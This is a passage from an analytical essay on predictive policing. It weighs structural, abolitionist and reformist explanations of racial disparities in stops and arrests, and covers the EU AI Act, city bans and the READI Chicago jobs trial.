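Removing either cause would prevent 20 of the 30 extra arrests, so each could be blamed for two-thirds of them. These shares overlap because unequal patrols and unequal stop rates multiply. If the forecast in another city added only 10 percent to patrol time, there would be 22 arrests. Removing the forecast would then prevent two of them and correcting the officers' behaviour would prevent 11, so it would be fair to call the officers' behaviour the main cause there. Hung and Yen's diagram would be the same for both cities.

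Finally, Hung and Yen cite the Los Angeles trial as support for their view that the bias was already there. The trial supports part of their argument, since replacing the algorithm with human analysts would probably not have made arrests much more equal. But it can't show that existing arrests were biased. If officers in Southwest had arrested Black people twice as often as their offending warranted on every day of the trial, the Black share of arrests would have been about the same on algorithm days and analyst days. The share would also have been similar on both kinds of day if officers had been fair. The analysts' maps might also share errors with the algorithm's, because both were based on reported crime.

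A trial would need some days or places without any police to measure how much of the disparity comes from policing itself. Mohler and his co-authors considered such a comparison and ruled it out as impractical and unethical. The control districts in Philadelphia and the comparison squares in Pittsburgh had ordinary policing throughout. All these trials can measure the effects of changing police maps, cars or instructions, but not the effect of sending police at all.

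## The case that the institution of policing produces the discrimination

No field trial has compared a policed city with an unpoliced one, so people who say that policing itself produces the discrimination argue from how the institution works. They use what philosophers call structural explanation, which explains what happens to people by the positions they occupy and the options those positions leave them. This kind of explanation can apply even when nobody involved is prejudiced or breaks a rule.

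### How a structure explains

The political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, introduces the idea with the example of Sandy, a white single mother who works in a suburban shop. Sandy has to move because a developer has bought her building to convert it into condominiums. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the flats near her job cost too much and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she can no longer afford, and she may end up homeless.

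Young calls Sandy's position a structural injustice, a harm that results from processes in which many people take part, most of them just going about their normal business. Nobody in the story has treated Sandy badly by ordinary standards, but Young doesn't regard her position as mere bad luck, because a city that leaves cheap housing to the market will predictably put some people in it. Past decisions are also part of the structure. For example, the route planners once chose for a railway still affects where Sandy can afford to live. But Young warns against treating a structure as something separate from people, since it exists only in what they do.

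Sally Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, shows what a structural explanation adds to an ordinary one. She borrows the example of a teacher who decides in advance that a class of 50 will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Her excellent paper helps explain why, but ten other students may have written excellent papers too. The teacher's rule explains why 49 students had to go without an A, however well they wrote.

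Suppose a commander expects every officer on a certain street to make five stops a shift. An officer's prejudice may determine which five people he stops. A fairer colleague would choose different people but would still stop five. Residents of a street without a target would not face those stops.

Haslanger's main example is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and can't afford childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75 percent of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to give up her job. Employers notice that women tend to leave and become warier of hiring them for well-paid work, which maintains the wage gap that the next couple will face. Lisa's choice is free and rational, but her preferences alone don't explain why so many women make the same choice. The philosopher Lauren Ross, building on Haslanger's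 work, describes this kind of structure as a causal constraint.

Some philosophers object to structural explanations because structures can affect people only through their beliefs and desires, so an explanation should stick to those. Haslanger replies by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When the Queen enters a room, Clyde stands up. Seeing her triggers the movement, but he stands rather than claps because he is her subject and etiquette requires it. In a street stop, the trigger might be a man putting his hand in his pocket. The structuring causes are the order that put an officer on that corner and the law that lets her treat the gesture as suspicious. An action can have both kinds of cause, so a structural explanation does not excuse an officer who is also prejudiced.

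Haslanger says structural explanations are more stable, because the outcome stays much the same when a different person occupies the position. If structure drives unequal stops, researchers should find that replacing the officers but keeping their orders changes little. The West Midlands search data fit this prediction fairly well, since an officer's ethnicity made no detectable difference to whom they searched, while their team did. The data are not decisive, because a prejudice shared by nearly all officers would also survive a change of personnel.

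### What the institution contributes

The choice of which offences to pursue shapes police work. Patrol officers deal with what they can see from the street, such as a drug sale on the pavement. If anyone investigates an employer who underpays fifty workers, it is more likely to be a labour inspector. People who spend more of their lives in public, often because they have little private space, therefore come to police attention more often for the same conduct. Legislatures define crimes, but commanders choose which to pursue, as New York's did when they moved marijuana enforcement into public housing.

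Sending police to a risky square on the map also exposes residents to a higher chance of a search, an arrest or the use of force. If the city sent a housing inspector instead, they might face an inspection. Much of what police do in these encounters is lawful. In *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform*, the law professor Amna Akbar (2020) describes a growing body of legal scholarship that treats police violence as routine and mostly legal. On this view, legality is no longer a reliable way to tell proper force from improper force. An auditor who looked only for broken rules would miss the lawful violence that these scholars object to.

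Segregation and disinvestment then shape where the police use their powers. Hung and Yen cite Sharkey and Marsteller, who found that racial and economic segregation was closely associated with violence in Chicago over five decades. Murder rates for Black residents of majority-Black neighbourhoods were close to those for Black residents overall, while rates for Black residents living elsewhere were very different. Danger in Chicago depends heavily on the neighbourhood, and segregation strongly influences who lives where. Nationally, Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to be poor, and poor Black people are twice as likely as poor white people to live in neighbourhoods of concentrated poverty.

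The work a department rewards also affects its data. An officer who spends an hour calming a family quarrel may have nothing to enter in a database, while a stop produces a record at once. LASER added a point for every police contact, so an officer's activity was counted as information about the person stopped.

A disparity can arise even when the records are accurate and officers treat everyone alike. In an example with invented numbers, past segregation has left most of a city's Black residents in Millbrook and most of its white residents in Fairview, each with 10,000 people. Police allocate patrol hours in proportion to robberies, which victims report at the same rate in both places. In both, officers make one stop every ten hours of patrol, one stop in ten uncovers an offence, and every 400 hours of patrol prevents one robbery.

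| | Millbrook | Fairview |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies a year without patrols | 60 | 20 |
| Patrol hours | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Stops | 600 | 200 |
| Stops of innocent people | 540 | 180 |
| Robberies prevented | 15 | 5 |

An innocent person in Millbrook is three times as likely to be stopped as one in Fairview. A bias audit that required equally reliable stops would find nothing wrong, because the hit rate is 10 percent in both places. Taking race out of the forecast would not help, since the forecast never used it. In *Algorithms, policing, and race*, the criminologist Pamela Ugwudike uses the term "bias elimination fallacy" for the belief that removing race would help.

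### Causes inside and outside policing

The disparity in Millbrook has causes of both kinds. If robbery there fell to Fairview's level, the same allocation rule would give both places equal patrols. If officers stopped people only on strong evidence, they would stop few innocent people in either place, even if robbery remained unequal. A police department can tighten its standard for stops by itself, but it can do little about wages, schools or mortgages, and it did not alone create the difference in robbery.

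People who blame policing sometimes cite poverty and segregation as evidence against the police without separating them from the effects of policing itself. In Chicago's 11th District, which had the most homicides in the city, residents also had shorter lives and more opioid deaths. Much of that disadvantage would remain if every officer left. Policing adds the choice to respond to the resulting problems with stops and arrests.

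Haslanger's later paper, *Systemic and Structural Injustice* (2023), distinguishes structures that are unjust in themselves from those that produce injustice only in combination with the structures around them. A rule that sends patrols to robberies would be harmless in a city where robbery was evenly spread, but when it is combined with segregation, most of the stops fall on innocent Black residents. Paying officers by the number of people they arrest would be a bad rule anywhere. Reformers and abolitionists disagree, roughly, about whether policing as a whole resembles the patrol rule or the arrest bonus.

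### The abolitionist account

Akbar traces her change of mind to a November 2014 talk in Los Angeles by Rachel Herzing, a co-founder of the abolitionist organisation Critical Resistance. Herzing said that American policing began with slave patrols in the South, and that diverse hiring, bias training, civilian review boards and prosecutions of officers had all failed to stop its violence. She argued that the only remedy left was to make the police obsolete. Akbar writes that she had never heard anyone argue this before and struggled for years to imagine a society without police.

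Akbar argues that legal scholars increasingly accept that police violence is built into the institution, but still propose reforms that invest in the police, such as more training or better supervision. She thinks these reforms restore the institution's legitimacy and leave its size and power intact. She wants reforms that reduce what police do and move police funding to housing, health care and schools, as steps towards a society that no longer depends on police or prisons.

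Other abolitionists focus on the history, scope or purpose of policing. In *Abolition Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts (2019) connects today's prisons and police to slavery. The sociologist Alex Vitale's book *The End of Policing* emphasises how far the job has grown, so that officers now handle homelessness, mental illness and school discipline. Mariame Kaba and Andrea Ritchie write in The Nation's *Why We Don’t Say “Reform the Police”* that police "exist to enforce existing relations of power and property", and that reform must fail because it rests on a mistaken view of what police are for.

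Vitale's claim is much easier to prove than the claim that the real purpose of policing is to keep the poor in their place. His requires evidence that police handle particular problems badly and that someone else could handle them better, which researchers can study one problem at a time. The claim about purpose is harder to test because police who stop burglaries in an unequal society protect the unequal distribution of property, but they also protect a poor tenant's television. To prove it, a critic would need cases where keeping order conflicted with keeping people safe and police consistently chose order.

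History can't settle the question either. Slave patrols help explain how some American police forces began, but an institution can outgrow its origins. British police did not grow out of slave patrols, yet they too stop and search Black people far more often than white people. That weakens slave patrols as a general explanation, though it also suggests that the problem extends beyond the United States. Ugwudike would point to coloniality, meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. The idea covers both countries, but it is so broad that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

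Abolitionists accept some reforms. Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals?*, say that a radical reform shrinks the system doing the harm, shifts power to the people that system affects, and leaves them materially no worse off. It also repairs past harm and tries out different ways of organising society. A bias audit that certified a tool for use would not shrink the system, but one that persuaded a city to close a programme without replacing it might.

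### The reformist account

A reformer can accept nearly all of the structural explanation and still reject abolition. On this view, policing discriminates because of its present rules, powers and rewards, which a legislature or police chief can change. The training courses that Herzing dismissed try to change officers without changing their orders. A structural reformer would instead stop rewarding officers for contacts, decriminalize minor drug possession or raise the standard of suspicion for a search.

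To support this account, a reformer needs cases where a rule change brought lasting relief to the people who bore the burden, and where officers did not find another way to do the same thing. The US Customs Service's shorter list of grounds for a search is a good case, although airports are simpler to police than streets. New York's steep fall in reported stops is more relevant, because it happened on the street and without the rise in crime that critics had predicted.

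Abolitionists can answer that getting that far took a lawsuit and heavy political pressure, and that a later mayor or court could undo it. That argument is about how long reform lasts. A critic who wants to show that policing cannot be reformed would have to show that similar changes repeatedly fail or are reversed because of policing itself and not just local politics. The critic would also have to show that people at risk of violence would be no worse off with fewer police, since a remedy that ended unequal stops but left more people dead would hardly be fairer.

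### Why accurate forecasts can still be unfair

The philosopher Duncan Purves argues that predictive policing can be unfair even when it is unbiased and effective. To make this conclusion harder to reject, he sets aside police abuse and assumes that abolitionism is false, that officers act in good faith and that forecasts are accurate. If he is right, better data won't guarantee fairness.

Purves begins with racial profiling. Many people think it wrong for police to pull over Black drivers more often, even if statistics showed that doing so caught more offenders, because innocent Black drivers would bear the burden of making everyone safer. Place-based prediction can have the same result without using race. In Millbrook, police stop innocent people 540 times a year, and each stop carries some risk of a mistaken arrest or worse. These harms come from more contact with police, even if no officer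 is prejudiced.

One reply is that Millbrook also gets most of the benefit. Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2004 that an unequal burden is acceptable if the group that bears it gains overall. David Boonin applied this to Black Americans, who are more often victims of crime and so gain more when crime falls. The invented figures fit their argument, because both neighbourhoods have 36 stops of innocent people for every robbery prevented.

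Purves answers with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Parry. An attacker is sawing through a lift cable to kill the passenger, and a passer-by could save the passenger by shooting the attacker. The passenger, a committed pacifist, refuses. Parry thinks the passer-by may not then shoot and say it was for the passenger's sake, because people have authority over whether others may use their welfare to justify harm.

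If four of five passengers refuse rescue, the passer-by may still shoot, because saving the one who consents is enough to justify killing a guilty attacker. Patrols also put innocent people at risk, which requires a larger benefit to justify. Purves concludes that when someone validly refuses protection, the benefit to that person no longer counts, but the burdens on everyone else still do.

Suppose half of Millbrook's residents validly refuse, and they would have been robbed as often as their neighbours. Then only 7.5 of the 15 prevented robberies count in favour of the patrols, and the number of stops of innocent people for each robbery counted rises from 36 to 72. Patrols that had seemed worthwhile might then be unfair.

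A refusal is not valid if it rests on trivial or bigoted grounds, such as the race of the officers. Purves thinks many Black Americans have much better grounds. Drawing on the philosopher Tommie Shelby, he says that people whom society denies a fair share of its benefits have less of a duty to obey its laws. He adds that many Black Americans have historical and statistical reasons to expect harm from police, and that parents and grandparents have a duty to protect the young men in their families, who face the greatest risk of police violence.

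How much this matters depends on how many people refuse, and Purves found no survey on predictive policing. A 2020 Gallup poll found that 19 percent of Black Americans wanted police to spend less time in their area, while 81 percent wanted them to spend the same amount or more. If 19 percent of Millbrook refused, about 12 of the 15 prevented robberies would still count, with 44 stops of innocent people for each one. So the argument is strongest where distrust is much deeper than the national average.

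Another difficulty is that police can't patrol a street for one neighbour and not for the next. A resident who declines protection for herself can't decline it for the shopkeeper downstairs. Purves accepts this, so he asks what proportion of residents refuse instead of giving each of them a veto.

Purves's argument is about prediction, but very little of it depends on software. A sergeant who sent the same 6,000 patrol hours to Millbrook after reading a paper list of robberies would impose the same burdens. Purves's argument therefore supports the claim that policing as now organised can treat people unfairly, even though he assumes that having police is legitimate.

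### A forecast compared with a camera

Purves's argument concerns who bears the burden, while Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, examine what makes the evidence for sending police good. They compare two systems. The first forecasts crime from historical records and sends patrols in advance. The second uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to them.

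If violence is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods, both the forecast and the camera send police there more often and expose innocent residents to mistakes. Yet many people feel that the forecast is less fair, and Loi and colleagues argue that existing standards can't explain why. Even if a city demanded stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, so that both systems had equal false-positive rates, the forecast would still seem worse. The idea that the forecast adds a new injustice to an old one doesn't explain the difference either, because police responding to the camera do that too.

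They explain this with a test they call the Counterfactual Independence Principle. An evaluator finds the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative and asks whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the evaluator asks whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. If not, the evidence fails the test, and officials should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens such as patrols and searches.

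Neighbourhood violence may be predictable because redlining, the refusal of mortgages in minority areas, led to segregation, poor schools and unemployment, which in turn led to crime. In a society without that history, violence would probably be spread more evenly, and last year's crimes would be little help in predicting where next year's will happen. A forecast of neighbourhood violence therefore fails the test. Camera footage of a man running from a shop passes, because it would be just as informative in a fairer society.

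Some forecasts would hold in almost any society. Pickpockets work in busy stations because crowds are distracted, and fights break out near bars because people drink there. Several break-ins on one block over a few nights suggest another one soon.

That last exception complicates the verdict on PredPol, which Loi and colleagues say relies on long-standing clusters of crime. By their reasoning, the temporary rise in risk that the software adds after a recent crime could pass while each square's background rate fails. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the flagged squares changed so little over a month that the background rate probably largely determined which squares were flagged. In Pittsburgh, the neural network was used to find temporary flare-ups and would have a better chance of passing than the one-year average, unless poverty and segregation also determined where violence flared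 up.

One problem with the test is that nobody can observe the fairer society. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, as it is for other judgments about what would have happened. A harder problem is that dependence on injustice comes in degrees, while the test allows only a yes or a no. If ending segregation would halve the difference in robbery between Millbrook and Fairview, past robberies would still be somewhat informative, and it is unclear which answer the test should give.

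The test also makes little difference to an innocent teenager whom officers search by mistake, because he bears the same burden whether a forecast or a camera led them to him. Loi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they note that cameras may be worse for privacy.

Their most useful conclusion for the structural explanation is that the same forecast can be objectionable when one institution uses it and welcome when another does. If a map of violence reflects decades of disinvestment, officials have a reason to hesitate before using it to increase searches, but an extra reason to use it for street lighting or mediation. They also accept that police presence can be supportive if officers act as neighbours who are there to help, so their argument does not rule out the reformist account.

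### People who need protection

Critics of policing have to address the fact that some groups are also much more likely to be victims of violence. In Chicago in 2017, Black men made up 72 percent of homicide victims, and a Black man was nearly 15 times as likely to be killed as other residents. Homicide records are too reliable for bias in them to explain this gap. A department that patrolled every neighbourhood equally would neglect the people in most danger.

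A structural critic can accept all this. The figure shows where people need protection, but not that police should provide it through stops, or that officers who come because of shootings should also make arrests for marijuana. The figure is also partly a product of segregation. Still, someone in danger tonight can't wait for housing policy to change, so the critic needs to know whether police save lives.

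The economist Aaron Chalfin and his co-authors studied what happened when police forces grew in 242 American cities from 1981 to 2018. They estimated that every ten additional officers prevented about one homicide a year and that, relative to population, about twice as many Black lives were saved as white lives. Larger forces also made fewer arrests for serious crimes, and the fall was greater for Black suspects. This makes sense if officers were deterring crimes that would otherwise have led to arrests.

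But larger police forces made more arrests for low-level offences such as disorder and drug possession, and disproportionately arrested Black people for them. So the same officers brought both the protection Boonin expected and the burden Purves described.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Kaba and Ritchie's claim that police fail to create safety for most people, but they don't show that the low-level arrests were necessary. The extra officers may have prevented killings simply by being visible, or the arrests may have contributed. Evidence from elsewhere favours the first possibility. Pittsburgh's foot patrols reduced serious violence with hardly any arrests, and in the trials of procedural justice training, both crime and arrests fell.

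The comparison was also only between more police and fewer police, so it cannot show whether spending the same money on something else would have saved more lives. Vitale could still be right, but the result means that a city that cut its police without an effective replacement should expect more deaths, disproportionately of Black people.

### What residents say they want

Public opinion poses a problem for abolitionists. *Abolition by Algorithm* reports that in June 2020, just after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, 41 percent of Democrats supported defunding the police and 19 percent supported increased funding. By October 2021, the Pew Research Center had reported that a growing share of Americans wanted more spending on police in their area.

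The Gallup figure of 81 percent is more relevant because it comes from Black Americans talking about where they live. It combines people who wanted the police to spend more time there with people who were content with the current amount, so it doesn't show that 81 percent wanted more. It is strong evidence against the claim that Black communities in general want the police gone. In an earlier survey, though, only 40 percent of Black Americans had a favourable view of the police, and 56 percent said police tactics were too harsh. Many people evidently want officers nearby but want them to behave differently, which supports the case for reform.

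Abolitionists could reply that residents are in the same position as Lisa. If a city offers police or nothing, asking for police is sensible, but it doesn't show what residents would choose if they had more options. This is a fair point about how to read the polls, but using it to dismiss residents' answers would be unfair, since the same reasoning could discount the refusals that Purves relies on. A better response is to ask residents about specific alternatives, including who should come when someone is armed.

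### Differences between police forces

Discrimination by police varies too much to be inevitable wherever there are police. Pasco County and Pittsburgh both acted on predictions, but only Pasco's deputies used them to harass families. Neighbourhood conditions explained much more of the extra police time in Black areas in Charlotte than in Austin. New York's police gave up most of their stops and still policed the city.

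Abolitionists can reply that disparities vary in size but rarely disappear, and the Black share of New York's stops did not fall when the number of stops did. Even so, officers there no longer stopped most of the people they would once have stopped.

A structural explanation should lead us to expect variation between departments, since they have different rules, priorities and surroundings. This variation counts against the claim that any police force would discriminate to much the same degree, and it gives reformers examples to learn from. But it doesn't show that the best existing force is fair. Even if Charlotte's police are going where residents need them, innocent people in the city's Black neighbourhoods may still face more searches and mistaken arrests because more officers are around.

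## What each explanation implies for remedies

People who disagree about why policing is unequal often want different remedies, even when they accept the same evidence. One example is a crime model for Chicago that Victor Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published in 2022. The model divided the city into squares about 1,000 feet across and predicted violent and property crimes in each one a week in advance. To study the police, the researchers raised the crime rate in the model by about 10 percent and looked at how many arrests it then predicted. Predicted arrests rose in wealthy neighbourhoods and fell in poor ones.

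The researchers concluded that when crime rises, police concentrate on wealthier areas and have less time for the rest of the city. They found a similar pattern in the city's actual records. Between February and the summer, crime rose by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in rich areas and fell elsewhere.

The study had no data on where officers were, so a shift in patrols is only one possible explanation. Busy detectives might instead drop the cases that are hardest to solve, which may be more common in poor areas. The study also left out drug offences and had no data on stops, so it shows something about how police respond to crimes such as burglary and assault, but not how often they search people. A neighbourhood could easily have too few arrests for burglary and too many searches of teenagers.

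### Four readings of the Chicago finding

For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about the model and bias in policing. Seven came from community organisations, six were researchers and five worked in or with the public sector. No police department was using the model at the time.

Several researchers thought the city should distribute its patrols differently. One said that residents of violent neighbourhoods ask for more police, and that these places are both over-policed and under-policed. The model's developers had also recommended allocating police by need, although one said in an interview that they did not want departments to use the model itself for that.

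One police officer saw no bias to correct. "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be," he said. He was interested in using the model and wanted to send more police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods to deter crime.

Other people rejected the tool. The leader of an organisation for people returning from prison said that it could never be neutral and that people who looked like the leader would suffer for it. A researcher made the more practical objection that nobody needed to develop an algorithm to reach the same conclusions about patrols.

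Many people from community organisations thought the finding pointed to segregation and disinvestment, and wanted the city to put money into neighbourhoods and alternatives to police. Some preferred to collect data on the police. One research group worked with victims of police violence to build a program that sorted complaints against officers. The program revealed department-wide patterns in complaints that official categories had mostly recorded as separate breaches of procedure.

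The finding can't settle this disagreement because each remedy depends on an assumption about what officers do when they arrive. A low arrest rate for burglary is a reason to send more officers if they mostly protect people, but a reason to send someone else if they mostly search people. Pittsburgh's foot patrols fit the first assumption and Pasco County's visits to families fit the second, so anyone who proposes moving patrols should also say what orders the officers will have.

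Ziosi and Pruss conclude that a response centred on affected communities would leave no room for crime prediction. Their interviews are too narrow to support that conclusion. They interviewed 18 of the 62 people they approached. Only two of the 18 had been directly affected by the criminal justice system, and several had never heard of the model. One community worker said that older Black residents ask for more police because it is the only tool they know. That may be true of some of them, but the researchers did not ask those residents.

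### Limiting or banning prediction

Better data, fairness constraints and wider audits are meant to fix the tool or how a department uses it, while training and tighter search rules are meant to change officers' decisions. Banning the tool should reduce unequal stops to the extent that its forecasts lead police to people they would otherwise have left alone.

Since February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data, such as their nationality, address or debts. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

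A police force that sent officers to someone's home solely because of a score would probably be breaking the law. If an analyst first reviewed the score alongside other information, the force could argue that it had not relied solely on profiling. Los Angeles analysts reviewed names before they sent out LASER bulletins, but many of the people they listed had little or no record of violence. A court would have to decide whether such a review was a real assessment or a formality.

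The Act treats many person-based systems outside the prohibition as high-risk. These include police tools that assess someone's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, and tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim. Developers will have to check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Before first using such a system, a public body will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. These duties amount to a mandatory bias audit with some wider questions added, so they share the weaknesses of other audits.

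The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight have not changed. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time. Civil liberties groups would object to the delay for a different reason, since police can use these systems for another year before the duties begin.

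Place-based forecasts mostly fall outside both sets of rules. A map of burglary risk doesn't predict what any particular person will do, so the prohibition doesn't normally cover it. The Act's list of high-risk police uses doesn't specifically mention crime maps either. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System would have been a harder case, because it counted known suspects living near each square on the map.

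This puts the strictest rules on the rarer kind of prediction, with some justification. Under LASER and Pasco County's list, officers went looking for named people, and many of those visits would presumably not have happened without the lists. In Los Angeles, by contrast, replacing PredPol's map with an analyst's made little measurable difference to who was arrested. Jabri's study is still a reason for caution about leaving maps unregulated, because racial gaps in arrests appeared to widen around squares that officers knew were flagged.

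Some American cities have gone further than the EU. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Its ban covers forecasts of places as well as people. The council can make an exception only if it finds that the technology rests on peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within the next year.

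It is hard to tell how the Santa Cruz ban affected residents. The police had stopped using PredPol about three years earlier, so comparing stops before and after June 2020 would not measure the effect of removing the software. The pandemic would also confound the comparison. The ban's clearest effect is to prevent a later police chief from quietly buying a similar product, which matters now that vendors include forecasting in wider packages.

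After a ban, police still have to decide where to patrol, and they usually rely on the same crime records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* suggests that going back to ordinary hot-spot maps could even widen a city's racial gaps, at least at first. A council that bans forecasts without changing how commanders assign patrols should expect only a modest change in who gets stopped.

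A city has good reason not to rely on a ban alone, but it can ban a harmful list and also rewrite its patrol orders. A ban is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to prove how much of a disparity the software caused. A city that can't get a vendor's data or its own patrol logs could reasonably decide not to use a tool it can't evaluate.

Hung and Yen suggest that banning these tools may be unrealistic and prefer better governance. Several cities had already passed bans when they wrote, so a ban is at least politically possible. They also discuss a middle course proposed by Andrew Ferguson, which would bar police from using a technology until technical experts and juries of local residents had approved it. Residents could then veto a technology before the harm occurs, whereas most audits come afterwards.

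Hung and Yen worry that such juries would work least well in the neighbourhoods that most need them. A jury can speak for a neighbourhood only if its residents share some expectations and are used to acting together, and violence and poverty make that harder. They would therefore invest in local organisations first, and give groups such as young residents and the campaign group Data for Black Lives extra seats on the committees that decide. Extra seats would bring in people whom officials seldom hear from. But whoever assigns the seats also influences the verdict, and the chosen groups may not represent the many Black residents who want police to spend at least as much time in their area as they do now. Choosing some jurors by lot from the affected streets would reduce that problem.

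### Using forecasts to offer help

Another approach is to keep the forecast but change the response to it. Hung and Yen want cities to treat a high risk score as a sign that someone needs support. The city would offer that person job training, education, health care or help finding work instead of an arrest or a warning. Several city departments would have to cooperate, because police usually can't provide these things. Neighbourhood groups would help decide what people need, the public could audit the system, and anyone whose rights it violated would be entitled to a remedy.

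The same approach could work for places. In Chicago in 2017, areas with more homicides also had more emergency room visits for dental problems. Both may reflect poverty, and a city that looked at them together might open a clinic as well as send a patrol. Canada already has "hub models" or "situation tables", where police share information about people at risk with schools, social workers, and addiction and mental health services.

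Mistakes also do less harm, because someone whom the city wrongly flags as needing a job can turn the offer down.

READI Chicago, a programme for men at high risk of gun violence, tested this idea. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme, which began in August 2017 with 2,456 men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. An algorithm picked some of the men from police records of arrests and victimisation, local outreach workers referred others, and staff found the rest by screening men leaving prison or jail. A lottery then decided who was offered an 18-month subsidised job along with cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the men practised noticing and changing the patterns of thought that lead to violence. Men in the control group could use any other services.

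The programme found men in extreme danger. Before the trial, 35 percent had been shot, and they averaged more than 17 arrests each. Over the next 20 months, the control group had 11 shootings and homicides for every 100 men. That was 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan and 2.7 times the rate for young men in the same neighbourhoods. Of the men who got an offer, 55 percent started the programme.

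Before seeing the results, the researchers chose to judge the programme by an index that weighted three kinds of serious violence equally. The index fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. This table shows each part of the index separately, comparing men who took part with similar men in the control group who would have taken part if offered a place.

| Over 20 months | Change per 100 participants | Percentage change | Adjusted p-value |
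|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 2.2 fewer | −65% | 0.13 |
| Times participants were shot or killed | 1.3 fewer | −12% | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violent crimes | 0.6 more | +11% | 0.7 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the programme had no effect. The researchers adjusted the p-values because testing three outcomes makes a striking result by luck more likely. At 13 percent, the probability is too high to establish that the programme reduced shooting arrests, but the fall was large enough to justify another trial. The other two results are so imprecise that the programme could have made either outcome better or worse.

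The researchers also weighted each crime by its cost to society, which made shootings and homicides count for far more than they did in the index. On that measure, harm fell by about half, and the programme's benefits were four to 18 times its cost. This result was statistically significant but depends heavily on the same small number of shootings. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, a summary from one of the trial's funders, opens with the null result. That is the fairer emphasis, since the researchers had named the index as their main test.

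The results differed greatly depending on how the men entered the trial. Among those referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent (adjusted p = 0.03), and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43 percent (adjusted p = 0.08). Among those the algorithm picked, no result was close to statistical significance. But only 37 percent of them started the programme, compared with 78 percent of the men referred by outreach workers, so the trial was much less able to detect an effect in the algorithm's group.

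Low participation shows a practical limit of working from a list. Outreach workers often couldn't find the men the algorithm had named. Some of those they found distrusted them, already had jobs or had moved away. The workers often knew the men they referred themselves, and had usually checked that those men were interested.

The outreach workers also seem to have known things that were not in police records. The algorithm estimated that its own picks had a 14 percent chance of involvement in a violent gun crime within 18 months, compared with 9 percent for the outreach referrals. But in the control group, the two sets of men had similar rates of gun violence. Another 231 men had too little recent contact with police to get a score. They were in fact at lower risk than the rest, so their missing records were not badly misleading.

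But the gains among outreach referrals came almost entirely from men to whom the algorithm also gave above-average scores. Bhatt and colleagues take this as a sign that people and algorithms choose better together than either does alone. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and only a quarter of the outreach referrals were in this group. The rest had lower scores or none.

The forecast was good, but only about 16 percent of the control group were arrested for a violent gun crime or reported being victims of one within 18 months. A police department that visited every man on the list as a likely shooter would therefore have been wrong about the great majority. The same forecast was good enough for a jobs programme to find people who were poor, traumatised and at high risk of being shot.

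The trial had other limits. The pandemic suspended in-person work in March 2020, when about a quarter of the follow-up period remained. Two of the three outcomes rely on arrests, which police don't make for every shooting. According to UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023), the researchers planned to measure outcomes again after 40 months, which should show whether any benefit outlasts the job.

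City-wide figures are encouraging but harder to interpret. WTTW's *Community Violence Intervention Investments Have Helped Reverse Chicago’s Shooting, Homicide Trends* describes a report that found the largest gains in safety in areas with more public money for community violence intervention. Chicago recorded 416 homicides in 2025, its fewest in six decades. But the money probably went to the most violent areas, which had the most room to improve, and crime was also falling in much of the country.

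Offers of help can also become a cover for enforcement. Chicago's police described visits to people on the Strategic Subject List as a way to connect them with services. In 2016 they attempted 1,024 visits and completed 558, and only 26 people came to a follow-up meeting. That same year the department said it had arrested 280 people with scores on the list in four gang raids. Hung and Yen point out that police arrested them for other reasons, such as gang involvement, not for being on the list. Even so, anyone who heard about the raids would have had good reason to avoid the visits. READI avoided some of this by having community organisations approach the men. A city that copies it should also forbid the police to see who has been offered a place, especially where schools and clinics contribute data.

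A service programme might also reduce violence without making stops fairer. In Millbrook and Fairview, the invented neighbourhoods in the previous section, police divide patrol hours in proportion to robberies. Suppose a jobs programme cuts Millbrook's robberies from 60 a year to 40 and the department still has 8,000 hours to use.

| | Before the programme | After, with the same total patrol hours | After, with patrol hours cut in line with robbery |
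|---|---|---|---|
| Robberies in Millbrook without patrols | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Patrol hours in Millbrook | 6,000 | 5,333 | 4,000 |
| Innocent people stopped in Millbrook | 540 | 480 | 360 |
| Innocent people stopped in Fairview | 180 | 240 | 180 |

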